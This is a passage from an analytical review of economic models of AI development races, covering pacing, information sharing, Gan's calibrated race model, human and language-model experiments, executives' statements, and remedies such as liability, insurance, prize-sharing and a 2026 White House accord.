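| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 periods | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods | 84% |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | Not applicable |

At a hazard of 1.0 or more, a firm has no reason to cheat even if its rival would never find out, because the danger from its own racing outweighs the lead it would gain. Below 0.5, pacing fails however quickly rivals detect cheating. Detection therefore matters most between these two levels. An outside evaluator working inside the company could speed up detection by reporting on models before their release, and Fudenberg and Koh give the research organisation METR as an example.

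Faster information about a rival always helps firms sustain pacing here, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can make a joint stop harder. A pacing firm keeps to the agreed pace unless it sees its rival cheat, so better monitoring only makes cheating less rewarding. A firm that is supposed to stop for good can wait for evidence that its rival has stopped, and with better monitoring it loses less by waiting. This suggests that monitoring is more useful when firms have already agreed on a safe speed than when each is waiting for the other to slow down first.

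### What the two models leave out

Both models assume two firms that have the same profit function and know the hazard. The argument for an upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if each can see the others stop, but the results on trust and deployment lags cover only two firms.

Disagreement about the hazard could make pacing fail even if monitoring were perfect. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, suppose one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm expects to gain by racing whatever the first does. Showing it exactly what its rival is building wouldn't help, because their disagreement is about the danger.

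Unequal firms may also have different cutoffs. A firm that earns more from each unit of capability gives up more by slowing down, so it will do so only at a higher hazard. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Waiting would be more attractive than the model implies if a pause freed researchers to work on safety, and less attractive if safety research depended on access to the newest systems.

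### Whether it helps to know a rival's capability

Firms may be able to see whether a rival is still developing without knowing how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues model how information about a rival's capability affects the level of safety a state chooses. Each of the two states chooses once, rather than adjusting its safety during the race. The model extends the race of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck, so the state with the better combination of capability and speed doesn't always win.

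How much a lead matters depends on a number m, called *decisiveness*. A state's odds of winning are e^(m × its lead). If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives it a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.25 gives it 82 percent. If m is 0, the outcome is pure luck.

As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, revealing capabilities lets a clear leader be careful but makes closely matched states cut back on safety. When m is 6 and each state considers a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.9), the paper's equations give a 63 percent risk for each of two states that know they are level. If both know that one is a full unit ahead, the leader takes every precaution and the overall probability of disaster falls to about 10 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reckless laggard wins.

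Which effect is stronger depends on m. In the main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, making capabilities public is safer than letting each state know only its own when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. When luck plays a larger part, a state gains less by cutting safety, and equally capable states that can see each other's capabilities become careful quickly. At m = 3, the risk between two equally capable states falls from 63 to 26 percent. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because much of their risk comes from weak states that gamble on catching up.

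Risk is lowest when neither state knows even its own capability, as Armstrong and colleagues also found. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. But a developer can hardly avoid learning how good its own systems are, so the practical choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with one historical case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private). In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and American intelligence believed that the United States was far behind. The United States built quickly instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the two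 sides were close. The United States attempted a launch in December, failed, and succeeded in January 1958. South Africa's secret nuclear programme set off no comparable race.

These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Four selected examples are not enough to separate the effect of information from the other differences between the races, and a rapid build-up is evidence of haste but not of how much safety anyone gave up. The missile case also involves false information as much as private information, because Soviet boasting was part of why the United States hurried.

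A known gap may be less reassuring if the side that is behind is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding when to deploy a technology they have not yet learned to make safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work, a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. Publishing the capabilities of two commercial rivals could therefore slow their race, but the same information might lead a government that feared defeat to deploy an unsafe system.

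## How large the gap is and whether people behave as predicted

Nobody has measured how much faster AI firms develop than they would under a common rule. Gan's model gives an illustrative figure, which depends heavily on the assumed scenario and the size of the prize. Two experiments and the public statements of AI executives provide some evidence of how people behave, but neither experiment includes a shared catastrophe.

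### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took four numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example, chose most of the others, and fitted the rest so that the model would reproduce these figures. These are the main ones:

| Input | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
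| Catastrophe probability if government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Racing labs' computing power spent on capability research | 50% | Imposed |
| Computing power spent on safety research | 5% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's value | 50% | Assumed |
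| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumed |
| Safety knowledge gained per month | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |
| Value of a head start (k) | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

Gan chose the value of a head start to make racing labs settle at 50 percent research. The model therefore can't be used to test whether labs race, but it shows what would have to be true of the contest if they did.

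The risk from racing doesn't depend much on the speed that Gan imposes. The probability of catastrophe would be 66 percent if racing labs spent 25 percent of their computing power on capability research, and 79 percent if they spent 75 percent. The common rule leads to the same outcome in each case, because it sets every lab's speed and so none gains a head start.

### The gap at 75 and at 25 percent risk

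In the baseline, the common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

The common rule nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06 percent of computing power. The labs still finish in under six years because their total computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. If computing power grew more slowly while they held back, they would take longer. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would achieve much less, leaving a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

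Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave this figure in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Gan considers it cautious for a full-speed takeoff, although median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent.

If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent when the labs race, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. The rule allows 0.72 percent of computing power for capability research, and Gan's formula for arrival dates then gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. The labs would still take more than twice as long as when racing, but the gap in risk would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

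The next table shows the effect of removing one or both causes of the excess speed. Its two middle figures for the lower-risk case are calculated from the shares of the gap that Gan reports.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labs race | 75% | 25% |
| No contest for the prize | 12% | 10% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | 8% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

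The two causes strengthen each other, so business stealing's share of the gap again depends on which cause is counted first. In the 75 percent case, its share is 91 or 39 percent, with an average of 65 percent. In the 25 percent case, it is 69 or 20 percent, with an average of 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average.

The balance shifts because a month's delay at racing speed saves only 1.7 points of hazard in the less dangerous race, instead of 8.3, while discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 points in both cases.

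The fitted value of a head start therefore changes with the level of risk. In the 75 percent case, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Applying the same fit to the 25 percent case gives only about 1.12, which would raise a lab's chance of winning against two equally matched rivals from 33 to 36 percent. But how much customers reward an early arrival shouldn't depend on how dangerous AI is. If a head start is worth as much as in the 75 percent case, labs facing a 25 percent risk would race faster than Gan assumes.

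### Where the fit breaks down

Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8 percent, 50 percent research is not an equilibrium, however valuable a head start is. At a 10 percent risk, a month's delay reduces the hazard by only 0.63 points. That is less than the 0.75 points that labs would give up even without a contest, so they would go faster than 50 percent. Labs might still race at these lower risks, but with a risk of 5 or 10 percent at full speed, a common rule could lower the probability of catastrophe by only a few percentage points.

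The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, as in the earlier nine-month example. This is a serious limitation because the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. Gan's baseline is at the slow end of that range.

Gan therefore also keeps the value of a head start at 0.075 and lets the labs choose their speed:

| Assumed takeoff at 50% research | Takeoff the racing labs choose | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
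| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | 7 months | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 79% | 8% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 36 months | 39 months | 66% | 4% |

Every row assumes that development at 50 percent research has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under that assumption, the gap is large however long the takeoff lasts. The model does not estimate how dangerous development really is, which matters far more than the length of the takeoff.

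### How large the prize is

The 50 percent research share fixes only the product of the prize's share of industry value and the value of a head start. A large prize that depends weakly on timing would explain it as well as a smaller prize that depends strongly on timing, so Gan has to assume one of the two. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times a lab's existing business. With the value of a head start held at 0.075, changing the prize has these effects:

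| Prize relative to one lab's existing business | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 29 months | 49% |
| 3 times | 18 months | 75% |
| 9 times | 15 months | 81% |

The longer the winner stays ahead, the larger the prize. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies to estimate how long a lead in AGI might last. Imitation tends to close the gap between them, but three things can widen it: better AI may speed up AI research, wider use may bring experience that improves the technology, and higher income may pay for more hardware.

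Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges and initial advantages lasting from 3 to 24 months. In about 21 percent of them, the follower tended to catch up. In another 28 percent, the lead persisted, but the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. In the remaining 51 percent, it was at least 100 times as high.

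These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. The most important input is whether a lead in technology reinforces itself, which it does in five eighths of the sampled range. Of the 2,024 runs that ended with a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a self-reinforcing lead. From the sampling range, I estimate that nearly four in five runs with a self-reinforcing lead ended with a gap that large, compared with about one in twenty of the other runs.

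If AI companies' leads behaved like those of Sytsma's economies, the winner's business could end up 30 percent larger than a rival's or 100 times as large. With a 30 percent lead, the prize would be worth 0.3 times the rival's business, and Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 2.1 percent a month and a probability of catastrophe between 12 and 33 percent. The prize would be worth 99 times the rival's business if the winner's were 100 times as large, and every lab would race at its maximum speed.

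A company's lead may not last as well as a country's, because staff can leave for a rival and customers can switch. Nordhaus also estimated that imitation erodes an innovator's share of the gains by about 20 percent a year. But in Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, and in Sytsma's work leads usually grow under that condition. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months, so a lab three months behind is only halfway when the leader finishes. In Gan's baseline, a three-month lead raises the leader's chance of winning only from 33 to 38 percent, which seems low if leads compound.

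In Sytsma's simulations, a longer initial advantage made little difference to whether a lead lasted. The follower tended to catch up in about 20 percent of runs whether the advantage was 3 months or 24, though the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from about 42 to 60 percent. Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and leaves out loss of control. This is appropriate for judging the prize, since a firm collects it only if there is no catastrophe.

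### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 points more that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

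A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a race of average length, the rules imply these expected payoffs in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against Safe | Always Safe against Unsafe |
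| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, a pair does much better if both players always choose Safe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe once, which earns an expected 103 points at 60 percent risk and 99 at 90 percent. As in the race solved by hand, each player gains by going slightly faster than the other.

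Participants chose Unsafe in 64 percent of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. As the race models predict, they took a lot of risk even where mutual caution would have earned them far more. But they responded much less to the level of risk than the models predict. In one version of the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han compare with their data, Unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. To fit the participants' choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that payoffs hardly influence which strategies spread.

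They had registered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent risk in advance, and the difference was close to zero (−0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. However, they added that group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as expected, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

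The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. Some of this may reflect habits that pairs developed together. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio for a player who had just chosen Safe fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

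The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a lead was instead estimated to raise those odds. Position is also hard to separate from habit in this game, because a player gets one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival.

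Players who were behind may have chosen Unsafe for the extra 1.4 points a round as well as to catch up. Under the rules, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose collects those points at no risk. In a race with a shared catastrophe, choosing Unsafe would endanger that player as well as everyone else.

In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so there is no hazard externality. No group developed the technology without a rival, so the experiment also can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Its most useful finding for AI races is that people seem to match their rival's recent behaviour, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model must do to slow down together.

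### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran 30 two-player races of the game with each of seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

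A model can match the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

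Describing the company's executive in the instructions as bold instead of very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed comprehension test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a round would change the state of the race. Its choices also depended on arbitrary labels. Changing the story around the game altered its play only when the letter P, rather than Q, stood for Safe.

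Results from races with more players don't support a simple effect of the number of firms. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. Simulations like these are better evidence about particular models and prompts than about how AI companies would behave.

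### What AI executives say

Leaders of AI companies have described their situation much as the race models do. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis at Davos in January 2026 about a pause "to give regulation time to catch up", he said he would advocate one if everyone paused. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

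In a World Economic Forum session with Hassabis, Amodei described the danger from AI as "a risk that if we all work together we can address". Both men preferred a joint pause, but neither offered to slow down alone. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

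Calls to pace the frontier grew louder in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for pacing after Amodei argued for it. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

If the executives mean what they say, the firms are going faster than they would jointly choose. This counts against Barnett's suggestion that labs which seem to be racing may think the risks are worth taking. The later comment in that debate proposed looking for labs that ask for international limits while continuing to race, and the September calls are close to an example of this.

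The statements also fit the middle range of hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where firms want to slow down together but may be unwilling to go first.

But wanting a joint slowdown doesn't show that the race is too fast for society. The two firms in the ordinary patent race at the start would also have earned more if both had slowed down, even though they faced no catastrophe, and their customers might have preferred them to hurry. Some critics of the September calls, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, similarly warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Protecting profits is a less convincing motive for the scientists' letter, although some of the signatories may have ties to AI companies.

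An executive who says "I would pause if everyone did" also gives up nothing until everyone agrees to pause, and one who planned to cheat would say the same thing. The statements don't specify how much the firms would slow down or for how long. The agreements companies sign are somewhat better evidence, and the voluntary White House accord that several of them joined that September set no limit on speed. But its terms may reflect what the government wanted as much as what the companies would accept.

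Actions that require a company to give something up would be more informative. If a lab held back a finished model and its rivals then delayed theirs, that would suggest the rivals were willing to hold back when others did. If they used the time to overtake it instead, their support for a joint pause would be much harder to believe.

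## Which remedies slow the race

Firms move too fast because each ignores part of the hazard it adds and can win the prize by arriving early. A remedy can make firms count more of the hazard, or it can reduce what they gain by arriving first. It can also limit speed directly, but this leaves both incentives in place, so someone has to enforce the limit.

### A common rule compared with one lab's restraint

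In Gan's model, a common rule fixes the share of computing power that every lab spends on capability research. No lab loses its place by slowing down, because its rivals slow down too. Gan compares this with a single lab that adopts the slower speed while its two rivals, who start at 50 percent research, respond as they like:

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab slows | Catastrophe probability, all three slow | Share of the common rule's reduction achieved |
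| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab slows down, most of the reduction in risk comes from removing its own hazard. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent research, a lab that slowed to 0.06 percent would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only 4 more points.

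Restraint also costs a lab money. In the earlier dollar example, each lab has an existing business worth 50 billion dollars and the prize is 150 billion. A lab that slows to 0.06 percent arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning. By Gan's formulas, its expected payoff falls from 24 billion to 19 billion, while each rival's rises from 24 billion to 51 billion.

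Rivals may speed up if a lab holds back only a little. Its restraint improves their chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But extra speed adds most to a lab's chance of winning when that chance is near one half, so with three or more labs, a better chance can also make extra speed more rewarding. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the value of one lab's existing business and speed up if it is smaller. With five labs, they slow down only if the prize is more than 15 times that value.

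If all three labs promised to slow down but nobody enforced the promise, interpolating between Gan's results suggests that a lab that broke it would do best at about 4 percent research. It would arrive after 35 months, while the others would need 69. Its expected payoff would rise from $79 billion to about $136 billion, and the other two labs' payoffs would fall to about $42 billion each. Preventing this would require an expected penalty of more than $57 billion for the lab that broke the promise.

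AI companies seem to see the problem similarly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want government-backed rules that hold every company to the same standard at the same time.

A charge on speed could replace the limit. Gan's racing labs accept a month's delay only if it reduces hazard by at least 8.25 percent, while the common rule requires only 0.25 percent. Each of the three labs counts a third of the hazard it adds, so a charge equal to a third of the 8-point difference would close the gap. For each month of earlier arrival, a lab would pay about 2.7 percent of its expected payoff, or about 2 billion dollars in the example. Nobody can observe how much earlier a lab will arrive because of this month's work, so a government would have to charge for something it can measure, such as computing power used in capability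 research.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for harm to others, so it addresses the hazard externality. In the race solved by hand, three firms settle at a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, although 5 percent would maximise their combined payoff. If a firm that causes a catastrophe survives it and has to compensate both rivals in full, the equilibrium probability falls to 10.4 percent. It stays above 5 percent because the firms still compete for the prize. Lowering it to 5 percent would require the firm at fault to pay more than three times the harm it did to its rivals.

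*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the necessary liability at 2D, where D is each of two players' loss in a catastrophe. The simplified payoffs given earlier show why this figure works. A player that deploys an unsafe system loses D itself, and if it must also compensate its rival, it loses 2D in total. The rival loses nothing. Deploying first is then better than waiting only if

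sV > I + 2(1 − s)D,

where s is the probability that the system is safe, V is its value and I is the cost of deployment. This is exactly the planner's condition. In the example with a deployment cost of 10, a 90 percent chance of safety and a loss of 100 to each player, liability raises the value at which a player deploys from 11 to 33. At 33 the player breaks even, so the "suicide region", in which players deploy at an expected loss, disappears.

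If the player at fault paid a government instead of its rival, the payment would have to be twice as large to delay deployment as long, because the rival would still fear the catastrophe and would still gain by going first.

Choi and colleagues reach a different figure because they also count the benefits that go to customers. Under the alignment condition described earlier, the right liability for a single firm is

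total harm × profit / (profit + consumer surplus).

If a system would earn the firm $1 billion a period, give customers a surplus of $4 billion and do $40 billion of harm if unsafe, this liability comes to $8 billion. With tests that catch three quarters of unsafe systems, the firm then skips testing only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 14.3 percent, which is the same threshold a planner would use. With full liability of $40 billion, the firm would skip testing only if that chance were below 3.2 percent, which is too cautious.

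That liability is not enough when firms compete, because it corrects their joint incentives but still leaves each firm with a reason to get ahead of the other. The earlier two-firm example assumed perfect tests, a market worth 100 million dollars a period and a 52 percent chance that a system was unsafe. Both firms released early when their liability was 100 million dollars. By the paper's formulas, either raising the liability to about 133 million dollars or cutting the first mover's later market share from 80 percent to below 56 percent would stop them.

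Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike, so that one firm's success is weaker evidence that the other will succeed. In this example, making the two systems' risks fully independent would not be enough to stop the early releases. First-mover advantages are also hard to reduce. A regulator can make it easier for customers to switch, but a lab that uses its own models to speed up its research keeps that advantage. Where governments can't change these conditions, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessments, such as the European Union's AI Act.

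Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth 100 billion dollars can't lose more than 100 billion, however large the harm. Suppose its system has a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that would cost other people a trillion dollars. The expected harm is 10 billion a year, but the company counts only 1 billion, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest.

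Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the company must carry $1 trillion of cover and the annual chance of a disaster is 1 percent, an insurer that expects to break even charges $10 billion a year, which the company pays whether or not a disaster happens. If slowing down would cut that chance to 0.4 percent, the premium would fall by $6 billion. Without insurance, the company's expected annual losses would fall by only $0.6 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's work. But insurers have little experience on which to base the price of covering such a disaster, and if several labs share the same flaw, claims could arrive at once.

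Insurance doesn't help with extinction, since an insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to charge for the risk. Tan argues that liability still deters firms from taking such risks, because smaller disasters and existential ones come from the same alignment failures, so a firm that makes its systems safer to avoid lawsuits also makes an existential disaster less likely. This is plausible for failures with a common cause, but a firm could prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a loss of control less likely.

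Courts could strengthen the effect by awarding more than the actual harm after a disaster that people survive, but the amounts quickly become impossible. Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of causing a survivable disaster and a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, a loss valued at 8,000 trillion dollars in the earlier break-even check. To make the firm account for the risk of killing everyone, damages for the survivable disaster would have to include an extra 400 trillion dollars, more than three years of world output.

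A government could instead charge developers for the risk in advance, as an insurer would, through a *Pigouvian tax*, which equals the harm done to others. Choi and colleagues cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who find that the standard version of this tax falls short of the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger. They propose separate rules for experimenting with a system and for releasing it to the public.

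### Sharing the prize

Prize-sharing acts on the other cause of the gap. If the winner gives part of its gains to the losers, arriving first matters less. Tan shows that there is a share that removes the suicide region. In the simplified payoffs, suppose that a successful leader hands a fraction S of the technology's value to its rival. The region closes at

S = d / (1 + 2d),

where d is each player's expected loss from catastrophe divided by the cost of deployment. With the numbers used above, the expected loss and the cost are both 10, so d is 1 and the winner has to give up a third. If the catastrophe would cost each player 1,000 instead of 100, the share rises to 48 percent. For very large catastrophes it approaches an equal split. At this share, players also deploy exactly when the planner would.

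One proposal for sharing is a *windfall clause*, in which a company promises to give away much of its profit if that profit becomes extraordinarily large. The money might go to rivals or to the public. The next table shows the equilibrium probability of catastrophe under both versions in the race solved by hand, with three firms.

| Part of the prize that the winner gives up | Split equally among all three firms | Given to the public |
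| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| 75% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| All of it | 5.0% | 0% |

The firms have to share most of the prize before the risk falls to an acceptable level, and if they share all of it, they develop at the speed that maximises their combined payoff. None of them has a reason to develop the technology if the whole prize goes to the public instead.

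Tan describes liability and prize-sharing as complementary, and results from the same race support this. The probability of catastrophe is 13.5 percent if the firms only share two thirds of the prize, 10.4 percent if they only compensate one another in full, and exactly 5 percent if they do both. Sharing the whole prize along with full compensation makes the firms too cautious. The probability then falls to 2.3 percent, because each firm pays for all the harm it causes but receives only a third of the benefit.

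Tan also sees prize-sharing as useful near the end of a race. Verification can slow development, but a player close to success may still be tempted to break out and deploy first, and sharing the prize makes doing so less profitable.

However, a windfall clause works only if the winner still honors it after the windfall. A winner whose economy or business is a hundred times as large as its rival's may be powerful enough to ignore the promise. The winner may also gain things it can't share as cash, such as military superiority or a founder's place in history.

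### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that complete openness removes both distortions. If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, all the labs always work from the same level of technology. A lab that does more research then brings the arrival date forward for its rivals as much as for itself, so it can't get ahead and the contest for the prize disappears.

The hazard externality disappears too, because each lab now ignores both the danger and the earlier arrival that its research brings the others, and these two effects cancel, as they did when firms in the hand-solved race shared the prize equally. The labs therefore stop at the same point as the common rule, where a month's delay reduces the hazard by exactly the discount rate. In the baseline, the labs devote 0.33 percent of their computing power to capability research when only the contest is removed. Publishing everything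 lowers this to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

The conditions are very demanding. If labs delay publication, whoever makes a discovery has a head start until it is published. If a lab can keep some research private, it has a reason to speed up that research. Each lab would also prefer to keep its own findings secret while its rivals publish, so someone would have to enforce the policy. Gan leaves out foreign labs, which could read the published findings without contributing their own.

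Gan's result assumes a fixed number of labs, but open publication would make it easier for new developers to reach the frontier. If each of them could independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk might rise even if every existing lab slowed down.

Publishing safety findings, or letting inspectors see how much computing power a lab spends on safety, avoids most of these problems. But neither policy ends the race, because a lab can still keep its capability research secret.

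### Mergers, commitments, public developers and resource limits

Governments can also change who takes part in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and riskier, which suggests that pooling the resources again would help. The hand-solved race gives an idea of how much this and other structural policies could achieve. Each row starts from three firms:

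| Policy | Catastrophe probability | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0% | 1.3 years |
| Two of the firms merge | 17.4% | 2.0 years |
| All three merge | 5.0% | 6.7 years |
| One firm commits to a speed of 0.20 | 22.9% | 1.5 years |
| One firm commits to a speed of 0.05 | 19.8% | 2.1 years |
| A small, cautious public developer joins | 23.9% | 1.2 years |
| A large, cautious public developer joins | 17.5% | 0.8 years |
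| Every firm has half the resources | 25.0% | 2.7 years |

A merged firm has the combined resources of its parts and would lose all of their businesses in a catastrophe, so it is more careful than either part was. The firm left out of the merger gains most. Its expected payoff rises from zero to about 15 percent of the prize, while each merging partner gains less than 7 percent, so firms may wait for others to merge. Whether mergers reduce the danger also depends on what causes it. In Polborn's model, where the most reckless firm alone sets the risk, merging many firms into two makes matters worse.

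A firm can gain by committing to a slower speed, provided that its rivals can see the commitment and the firm can't go back on it. If one firm commits to a speed of 0.20, its rivals slow from 0.250 to 0.241, and its expected payoff rises from zero to about half a percent of the prize, which is nearly the most it can gain this way. If it instead commits to 0.05, the speed that would be best for all three firms, its expected loss is 9 percent of the prize. Voluntary commitments are therefore likely to be modest even when sincere.

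The public developer in the table keeps to a speed of 0.05 and leaves the firms nothing if it succeeds. With the same resources as one firm, it has only a 6 percent chance of finishing first and makes almost no difference. With ten times the resources, its chance rises to 39 percent. In both cases the private firms go slightly faster because their prospects are worse. A cautious public project makes the race safer by winning, so it needs enough resources to have a good chance of doing so. Replacing a private firm with a public developer would help more than adding a small one, because the effect is the same as if that firm committed to a speed of 0.05.

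Limiting resources, for example by restricting the supply of chips, delays the technology but has little effect on the risk in this race. Its effect even changes direction with the number of firms:

| Number of firms | Catastrophe probability, full resources | Catastrophe probability, half resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 27.0% |

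Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found this reversal in their fuller model. More resources bring the outcome sooner, so firms take more care when they are few and expect to gain, and less when they are many and expect to lose.

The race solved by hand does not include safety research that improves over time. If safety knowledge grows every month regardless of what the firms do, as in Gan's model, the extra delay from limiting resources is valuable in itself. Whether to restrict chips therefore depends mainly on how much safety research would achieve in the extra months.

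### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

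1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

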